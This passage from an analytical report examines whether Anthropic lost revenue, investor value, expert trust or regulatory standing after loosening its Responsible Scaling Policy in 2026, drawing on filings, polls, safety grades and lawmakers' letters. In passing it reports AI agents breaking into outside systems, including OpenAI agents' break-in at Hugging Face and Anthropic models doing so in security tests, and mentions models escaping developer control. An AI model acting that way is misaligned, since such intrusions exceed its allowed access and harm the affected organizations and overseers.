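The timing doesn't fit well. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full one after the change. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, narrows down when the slowdown began by using Anthropic's statement that its annualized revenue was $65 billion in July. That is about $5.42 billion for the month. If revenue then grew at a steady monthly rate g, the final third-quarter total gives

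5.42 + 5.42(1 + g) + 5.42(1 + g)² = 16.96

which makes g about 4%. Annualized revenue had been $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the investment site inter.capital, so growth from then until July averaged about 33% a month. The break came in August and September, more than five months after version 3.0.

Large customers often sign annual contracts and can leave only at renewal. Renewals fall throughout the year, so departures caused by version 3.0 would have been spread out, not bunched in late summer. This weakens the best argument for blaming version 3.0, which is that contracts delayed the departures.

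The size of Anthropic's revenue shortfall in the third quarter depends on the expected trend. If revenue had risen by the same dollar amount as in the second quarter, it would have been $18.4 billion, about $1.4 billion more than it was. Matching the second quarter's 144% growth would have meant $28.2 billion, a shortfall of $11.3 billion. The first standard is more sensible, because growth of 144% a quarter would bring Anthropic's revenue to $1 trillion a quarter by the third quarter of 2027.

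Anthropic attributed about $600 million of the decrease to contractual discounts and to price cuts that came with new models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That leaves roughly $820 million, or 5% of the quarter's revenue, that lower prices don't explain.

The rest has many possible explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, blames the quality of the models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he says people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' complaints about data retention and claims that usage dips in the summer. Blodget also suggests the season, along with competition from cheaper Chinese models and the possibility that Anthropic couldn't meet demand.

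The prospectus provides some support for that last idea. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. A company losing customers would have less reason to pay extra for short-term compute, although some of the compute may have gone to research.

Customers had been complaining about cost for months. In two complaints unrelated to the RSP, an AI consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

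OpenAI is the obvious comparison because it made no similar change to its framework in early 2026. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue in July at about $100 billion. If that means OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI had about $35 billion and had grown by at most 75% since the end of 2025, while Anthropic had grown about sevenfold. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap in growth.

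Mowshowitz says Anthropic then lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter. A much simpler explanation than version 3.0 is that customers were responding to a competitor's release of a better model. For version 3.0 to be the cause, they would have had to ignore it while Anthropic was far ahead and start caring about it when that model came out.

### Customers who objected to a safeguard

One explanation for the slowdown involves an added safety measure rather than a weakened commitment. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes this as part of its safety work. The rule mattered most to organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

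Microsoft told employees not to use one of these models, Claude Fable 5, in the internal version of its coding tool GitHub Copilot. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years, and that employees could still use Claude models that retained no data.

The customer acted within days and gave the new rule as its reason, which meets two of the tests for a real cost. The third-quarter slowdown fails both tests when version 3.0 is the proposed cause. Nobody has published how much revenue Anthropic lost because of the new rule.

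After a major customer restricted its use of Claude because Anthropic had become more careful, Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule. On November 23 it began allowing business customers to keep their prompts and the model's responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Whether this weakens the safeguard depends on how easily Anthropic can still examine the data when it suspects misuse.

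It makes sense that customers would react faster to the retention rule than to version 3.0, because a retention rule affects a company's own secrets on the day it takes effect, and the company's lawyers have to approve it. The pause commitment protected everybody from a danger that hadn't arrived, so no single customer lost much when Anthropic removed it. Some customers may have been relieved, because a pause could have delayed a model they wanted to buy.

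### How large a loss would show up?

In the first seven months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 33% a month, or roughly 1% a day. At that pace, a company that permanently lost 5% of its revenue would return to its previous revenue in less than a week, and one that lost a quarter would do so in about a month.

The quarterly totals are an even cruder measure. Suppose customers angry about version 3.0 had reduced Anthropic's second-quarter revenue by 10%. The loss would have been almost $1.3 billion, and without it, revenue would have grown by 171% instead of 144%. No outsider had a forecast precise enough to notice the difference, so a loss would have had to be well above 10% of revenue, or more than $1 billion, to stand out. Growth was slower in the third quarter, but even then any of the reasons above could have caused a $1 billion loss of revenue.

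The loss of a very large customer would be easier to spot. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and its five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them had left over the RSP, Anthropic would probably have had to tell investors. But a hundred smaller business customers, each spending $100,000 a year, could have left in protest without anyone outside the company noticing. Together they would spend $10 million a year, which Anthropic took in every hour and a half or less during the third quarter.

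Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many customers who buy this way choose Claude from a list of models and pay for it on their existing cloud bill. They are probably less likely than most customers to follow changes to a safety framework.

### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that a loss of trust could hurt it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Nolan also reports a warning that employees might leave if they feel the company isn't living up to its values. Only the warning about employees concerns a penalty for falling short on safety, because the Pentagon dispute arose over restrictions that Anthropic kept.

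These warnings suggest that Anthropic's lawyers and executives consider such harm possible, which matters because a penalty deters only a company that expects one. They aren't evidence that any customer or employee has left. Companies list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, which gives them an incentive to list too many. The risks in Anthropic's filing include human extinction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in that filing and 15,600 in Meta's.

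If anything, the filing is slight evidence against a large loss. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a harm as a mere possibility after it had already occurred. Anthropic reported things that had happened, such as its models breaking into outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If Anthropic had known of a comparable loss from the RSP changes, leaving it out or describing it only as a possibility would have been risky. A smaller loss, or one Anthropic hadn't noticed, might not appear in the filing.

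An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that safety is central to the brand and that a failure could damage business customers' trust, but he is referring to AI agents that cause harm while they have access to a customer's systems. Loosening a safety framework doesn't necessarily lead to such an accident, which could also happen with the framework intact. Customers would presumably mind the accident more than the loosening.

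### What investors paid

Anthropic's valuation rose after version 3.0 took effect. On February 12, 2026, twelve days before that, the company announced a funding round that valued it at $380 billion and reported annualized revenue of $14 billion. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which made the company worth about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026).

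Most of that rise follows revenue, so the amount investors paid per dollar of revenue is more informative. The November rows use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, before version 3.0 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| November 18, sale price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |
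| November 19, first trades | $2.0 trillion | $68 billion | $30 |

The ratio fell between February and May, after Anthropic removed the pause commitment. But investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because it has less growth ahead of it. The ratio also later rose above its February level, although Anthropic never restored the commitment.

Some investors had hoped Anthropic would be valued at more than $1.5 trillion. Technopolis News reports that the company was aiming for roughly $2 trillion several months earlier, and a few investors predicted that it would reach $2.4 trillion once trading began. In the meantime, Anthropic's growth had slowed and AI shares had fallen. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) describes weeks of volatile markets as investors wondered whether valuations had risen too far too fast. Even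 so, Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at a price above the $70 to $78 it had first asked for.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, notes that a group of scientists had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before. The buyers in a separate $26 billion private sale included Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft, which had told its own staff to avoid Anthropic's newest model.

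The investors who stayed away cited the price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned doubts about competition and the size of the market. The research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

The share price could still include a small discount for the weakened policy. Each dollar of the share price corresponds to about $18 billion of Anthropic's value, so if investors had taken $5 off because they no longer trusted its promises, the company would have lost $90 billion in value. Even a discount that large could be hidden, because the shares gained $28.50 between the sale and the first trades for reasons unrelated to safety policy. Investors do react to news they care about. Mowshowitz says prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% when it disclosed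 its third-quarter revenue.

Unhappy shareholders also have few options besides selling. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special class of stock, so other shareholders couldn't force the company to restore the pause commitment even if they all agreed.

It's also possible that investors liked version 3.0. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of AI that dramatically speeds up its own progress. According to Karnofsky, crossing that threshold under the previous version could have led to a long pause. Version 3.0 no longer requires Anthropic to stop there. Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. For anyone who bought shares in November, a promise that could halt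 the company while it owed that money would have been a serious financial risk. We can't tell from the share prices how much removing the promise was worth, but it could well have outweighed any discount for lost trust.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, as Nolan recounts, in the same week that it loosened the RSP. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September.

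Anthropic therefore lost a customer by keeping a restriction. The customer stated its objection and the losses followed immediately, so the cause does not have to be inferred from revenue figures. The known contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, little more than a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The indirect damage could be larger if other customers hold back, as the prospectus warns they might, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

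The comparison with version 3.0 has limits. The restrictions were terms of use, not part of the RSP, and the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing a request rather than responding to its consistency. Unlike ordinary customers, a government can also tell every federal agency to stop using a company's products at once. Still, a company deciding which commitments to keep would see that keeping one had lost Anthropic government business within days, while loosening another had no visible commercial cost.

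Some consumers reportedly pushed in the other direction, deleting ChatGPT and moving to Claude in protest after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. If the reports are right, this was a real and unusually fast customer response, but it followed a dispute over surveillance and weapons that anybody could understand from a headline, without comparing two versions of a policy document.

Protests like this show up first in app downloads and uninstalls, which can jump for a few days without changing revenue much, since most people who use either app pay nothing. Even if the effect lasted, it probably added only modestly to Anthropic's income. About 85% of the company's revenue comes from businesses, so consumers accounted for roughly $710 million in the first quarter. If consumer revenue had doubled in the second quarter, and every new subscriber had come from ChatGPT, that would explain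 only about a tenth of the quarter's growth. Despite any advantage it gained from the protest, Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI by the third quarter.

The dispute makes it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of version 3.0 in the weeks when a reaction was most likely. Suppose the new policy cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue in March, and nervous government contractors cost it another 3%, while people who admired its stand against the Pentagon added 4%. Nobody would notice the net loss of 1% against monthly growth of 33%. If admirers had added 6% instead, the net effect would have been a gain of 1%, and an observer might conclude that customers approved of the new RSP.

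The Pentagon dispute may also have reduced the penalty itself. Customers who heard only one piece of news about Anthropic that week most likely heard that it had stood up to the Pentagon on principle. Customers who learned about version 3.0 later may have judged it more gently because they already had a recent reason to think well of the company.

Anthropic had more trouble with the government in June, when an administration order affected its newest models. Fortune (2026) described the standoff that month as a threat to revenue. The data retention rule also took effect in June, and growth slowed shortly afterward.

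## Did the public and outside experts respond?

There is plenty of evidence about how the researchers, advocates and journalists who follow frontier safety frameworks reacted to the weakened commitments, but almost none about how everybody else did. Most people have never read a framework. This small group reads each new version closely, and some of them notice a missing promise on the day it becomes relevant, as Lovely did with ASL-4.

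### What pollsters have asked

To find out whether a company lost public trust by weakening a commitment, a pollster would have to ask about trust in that company before and after the change, and check whether people had heard the news. No published survey seems to do this for OpenAI's compute pledge, the late model cards, or any of the rewritten frameworks.

Most polls ask about AI in general. In Pew Research surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to more than half, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). People can feel this way without having heard of any safety commitment, and they might be just as concerned if the companies had kept all of them.

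Public opinion of AI also changes for reasons unrelated to companies' safety commitments. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in a survey of October 1–5, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favorability rose ten points within weeks of OpenAI breaking up its Preparedness team. That timing doesn't show that Americans approved of the breakup, and a ten-point fall after a company weakened its commitments would be equally hard to interpret.

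Survey questions about trust come closer to measuring the public's response. On November 13, 2026, YouGov asked Americans *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), but the question covers all the companies' leaders at once. A CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 18- to 34-year-olds asked about individual leaders. About three-quarters didn't trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, The News International reports.

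That survey came out six months after Anthropic removed its pause commitment, but without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether the removal caused Amodei's slightly worse result. Amodei is also less famous than the other two, and some respondents may not trust a name they don't know. The young adults had other reasons for distrust too. The same article mentions anger about data centers and fear for jobs, and Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) adds the belief that AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers.

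Even well-timed polls could miss a real reaction. If 5% of adults heard that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, and a third of those stopped trusting the company, overall trust would fall by 1.7 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.4 points. Reducing it to 1.7 points would take nearly 7,000 people in each poll.

An experiment like Tomz's would be cheaper. Researchers could tell half the respondents that a company had dropped a promise, tell the other half that it had never made one, and compare how much the two groups trust the company. The difference would estimate the penalty among people who know about the change (A in the earlier model), but not how many people find out.

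### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. For the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. Their averaged scores use the American scale, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B− 2.7 and a C+ 2.3. One of the seven was Robert Trager, who co-wrote the crisis bargaining paper discussed in the first section.

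| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |

Anthropic removed its pause commitment between these two editions and kept its grade. OpenAI's grade fell, although its main rewrite of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, well before the winter edition. The overall grades therefore correspond poorly to the weakened commitments.

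OpenAI's drop may be tiny, because its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. The reviewers also had two new indicators to consider, on major incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without any change in how it treated its promises.

Anthropic got a C in the first edition in 2024, when the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Its grade had risen to a C+ by the winter of 2025, although the company had loosened parts of the RSP twice that spring.

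The index is a crude measure of this because frameworks are only one of the six areas it grades. If all six counted equally, cutting a company's framework grade by a whole letter would lower its overall score by only 0.17. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, so Version 3.0 may have kept it from getting one. Outsiders can't check because the institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

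The written comments were much harsher than the grades. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0. News coverage picked up this criticism, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat and reported the grades second.

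Axios published its article on July 7. Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in version 3.4, which took effect the next day. One day is too short for the index to have caused the change, and the addition isn't what the reviewers asked for.

### A matter of trust

The most detailed public criticism of version 3.0 came from Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer cited earlier as thezvi. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that being right to break them doesn't excuse it from the consequences. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment, though. He thinks it is better to admit that a promise won't hold than to break it silently later, and he thanks the company for admitting this in advance.

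This is the purest case of an audience cost so far, because Mowshowitz separates his objection to the inconsistency from his opinion of the new policy. By contrast, most of the employees who left OpenAI and Anthropic objected to what the companies were doing. Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong administrator, takes the same position as Mowshowitz, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable.

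In response, Mowshowitz now reads all of Anthropic's commitments, including the new ones, as "only statements of intent". He has more confidence in a stand the company takes today, such as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, than in one it says it will take later. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly hurts the company.

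This was the second disappointment for some critics. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic did push the frontier, the employees pointed to the RSP as the reason not to worry. Anthropic's defenders reply that it never formally promised to stay behind the frontier. Mowshowitz grants that it may not have, but says the company should have known that people were making major life decisions in the belief that it had.

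In a second post, on the policy's details, thezvi objects that nothing in version 3.0 works as a requirement a model must meet before release. He also wants a firm commitment to keep the physical ability to pause, because a company that has never prepared for a pause may not seriously consider one.

### How two GovAI researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund describe their first reaction to version 3.0 as "rather negative". They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but they do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptable and then justifies releasing it anyway.

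They became more positive after working through Anthropic's options. The company could keep the commitment and pause, which by its own account would end its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return. They prefer the last option, and they value the Risk Reports because no other developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

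The argument has merit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to offer as little as it did. Williams and Freund themselves suggest inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning calls for.

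Another defender, a researcher known as davidad, went further. Quoted by thezvi, he said voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps toward an international agreement. He no longer considers such an agreement plausible and thinks racing is the best option for most people alive today. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed only with his point about voluntary commitments, and added that the new ones "still have some heft" because third parties can verify more. Habryka replied that a company can't experiment with firm commitments to find out which work, because commitments it keeps changing aren't firm.

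People who had less trust to begin with lost less of it. Williams and Freund say they were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the RSP had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now. She saw the change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety".

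This fits Chaudoin's finding about people with settled views. The people most likely to penalize Anthropic were those who had believed it and defended it to others. After the change, some of them were angry, but others worked at the company or agreed with its reasons.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic responded more quickly to critics on another subject in October 2026. The company had been circulating a draft federal AI safety bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and most thought Anthropic's was weaker.

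Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

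The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also criticizes the draft's rules for letting outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

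Within three days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to four criticisms. Mowshowitz reproduces his answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said the company would update the text on overriding state laws to make clear that states keep an important role. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds, which came from California law. But he defended a demanding standard for the court's power to block a model, and offered only to keep talking about it.

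Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied. He thinks a dangerous model has to come down before anyone argues about it in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

Cimino listed the criticisms and said which one would change the text, so the cause is unusually clear here. By contrast, months of criticism of version 3.0 produced a clarification that Anthropic was allowed to pause and, later, the line about strongly considering a pause. Three things probably explain the different results. First, version 3.0 was already in force when most outsiders read it, while the bill was a draft for discussion. Second, Anthropic could adopt version 3.0 without anyone else's agreement, but a bill needs votes, and lawmakers can ask safety groups what they think of it. Third, rewording a section on state law is a small concession, while restoring the pause commitment could one day stop Anthropic's main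 business.

If that's right, experts have the most influence before a decision is final, when someone they can persuade has a say in it, and when the decision-maker has little to lose by giving in. Criticism of a safety framework usually meets none of these conditions, because the company publishes the framework already finished and needs nobody's approval.

Cimino promised a revision of the bill, though it might not improve it. On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay with his own principles for AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside the company.

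### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The bill made Calvin "viscerally angry", and Anthropic's response to the criticism led him to ask what kind of company Anthropic was. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year, and Amodei answered him publicly and at length. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer | A weakened safety commitment? |
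|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in compute deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on automating AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call to pace the frontier | No |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP | Needed for flexibility | Yes |
| A separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Needed for flexibility | Arguably |
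| A letter to Congress playing down Claude's break-ins, later walked back; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Could have been handled better | No |

Amodei then listed choices that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's AI transparency law when that was politically risky, running strict filters against biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model, refusing the Pentagon's terms, and not selling to companies based in China. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. He also said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism nearly every day.

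Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's list also includes a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. The contribution has a definite size, but it's hard to put a dollar value on a delayed model or a political risk, so readers can't simply add up the two sides.

The lists are also evidence of different things. In Fearon's terms, Amodei's examples are mostly sunk costs, and they are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. The pause commitment was an example of tying hands, and Calvin objects that version 3.0 removed that constraint. A company could do everything on Amodei's list and still leave outsiders unable to rely on its next promise. Amodei conceded mistakes over the letter, the comment and the bill, but not over the RSP.

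### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that Anthropic uses its image as a careful developer to win over shareholders, staff and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

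The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. A photograph in Combs's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) shows protest messages outside Anthropic's headquarters.

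The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic openly announced version 3.0 and explained it at length, but its list of notable changes in version 2.0 left out the wider exception for rivals.

The statement is also weak evidence of a penalty for loosening the RSP alone. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges from the center's announcement: that Anthropic loosened its RSP, that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, and he is unlikely to object to the loss of the pause commitment. Other signatories lead campaigns for authors' rights or open-source AI.

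Some of those involved have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI in 2025. These ties gave investors a reason to discount the charges, though they don't make the charges wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, also signed, four months after the institute's index had ranked Anthropic first. David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, signed too. Their signatures are consistent with the ranking, because the top company still got only a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. But the overlap means that the index and the statement aren't fully independent. The circle of people involved is small. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Calvin works.

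The statement names only Anthropic, although xAI had just received an F for safety. The organizers say they chose Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Critics singled out the developer with the best safety grade because it had promised the most, so a company that had never claimed to be careful would have given them less to object to.

The signatories urged people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they didn't ask it to restore a particular promise or change a particular rule. Cimino could answer critics of the bill by offering to rewrite a section, whereas Anthropic could have satisfied the signatories only by changing its whole strategy. Investors, who had the most immediate power that week, bought the shares anyway.

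## What did lawmakers and regulators do?

Governments, unlike critics and customers, can demand documents and, once a law makes a promise binding, fine a company for breaking it. US senators and British parliamentarians began by writing letters about specific missed commitments. Stronger responses came later, and most had other causes.

### Letters about missed commitments

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Sam Altman a letter with twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. In a footnote to that question, they cited Kahn's Fortune article from two months earlier.

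When they described OpenAI's pledge, the senators left out the words "secured to date", which made it sound much larger than it was. They also asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. That answer meant he did not have to provide the percentage, and he did not provide it.

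OpenAI also told the senators that it wouldn't enforce most non-disparagement agreements, but it had told staff much the same in May. The senators had asked for a promise that former employees could still sell their shares after criticizing the company. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity. That didn't address the request, because someone can own shares without being able to sell them.

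The most concrete change was in government testing. The senators' letter asked OpenAI to let the government test its next model before release. Altman soon wrote that the company was working on an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested AI models at the time. The institute announced the agreement at the end of August. Altman had described the talks as already under way, so the letter may only have sped them up.

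Other lawmakers wrote to OpenAI that summer. According to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions" and wanted to know whether federal intervention was necessary. Grassley, a Republican senator, objected to agreements that stop employees from talking to regulators and cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. Congress passed no law in response to these letters.

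In Britain, 60 members of the two houses of Parliament signed an open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025. Google had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, and the signers accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI had organized the letter.

The signers asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, which would have stopped the company from delaying a model card by labeling a model "experimental". They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. It didn't agree to the new definition or the timetable, and nobody had the power under the Seoul text to make it do so.

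The letters of 2026 had more force behind them, but they were about a specific event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company about it. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, sent OpenAI questions on August 10 and got a reply three weeks later. He called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for.

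A state attorney general who gets an unhelpful answer can issue a subpoena. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). No one had issued a subpoena over the compute pledge.

### Laws that make frameworks binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first American law to require a frontier safety framework. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these companies must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and then follow it. These risks are incidents that cause more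 than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

SB 53 requires the company to describe how it sets its risk thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages models it uses only internally, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards. The company must also publish a report summarizing its assessment of these risks no later than the day it releases each new frontier model. Under this law, Google could still have argued in 2025 that an experimental release was only for evaluation, which is exempt, but that argument would have been hard to defend once anyone could use the model for free.

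New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, which meant dropping both provisions. New York remains stricter on incident reporting, giving companies 72 hours where California usually allows 15 days.

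The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of what they have promised. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

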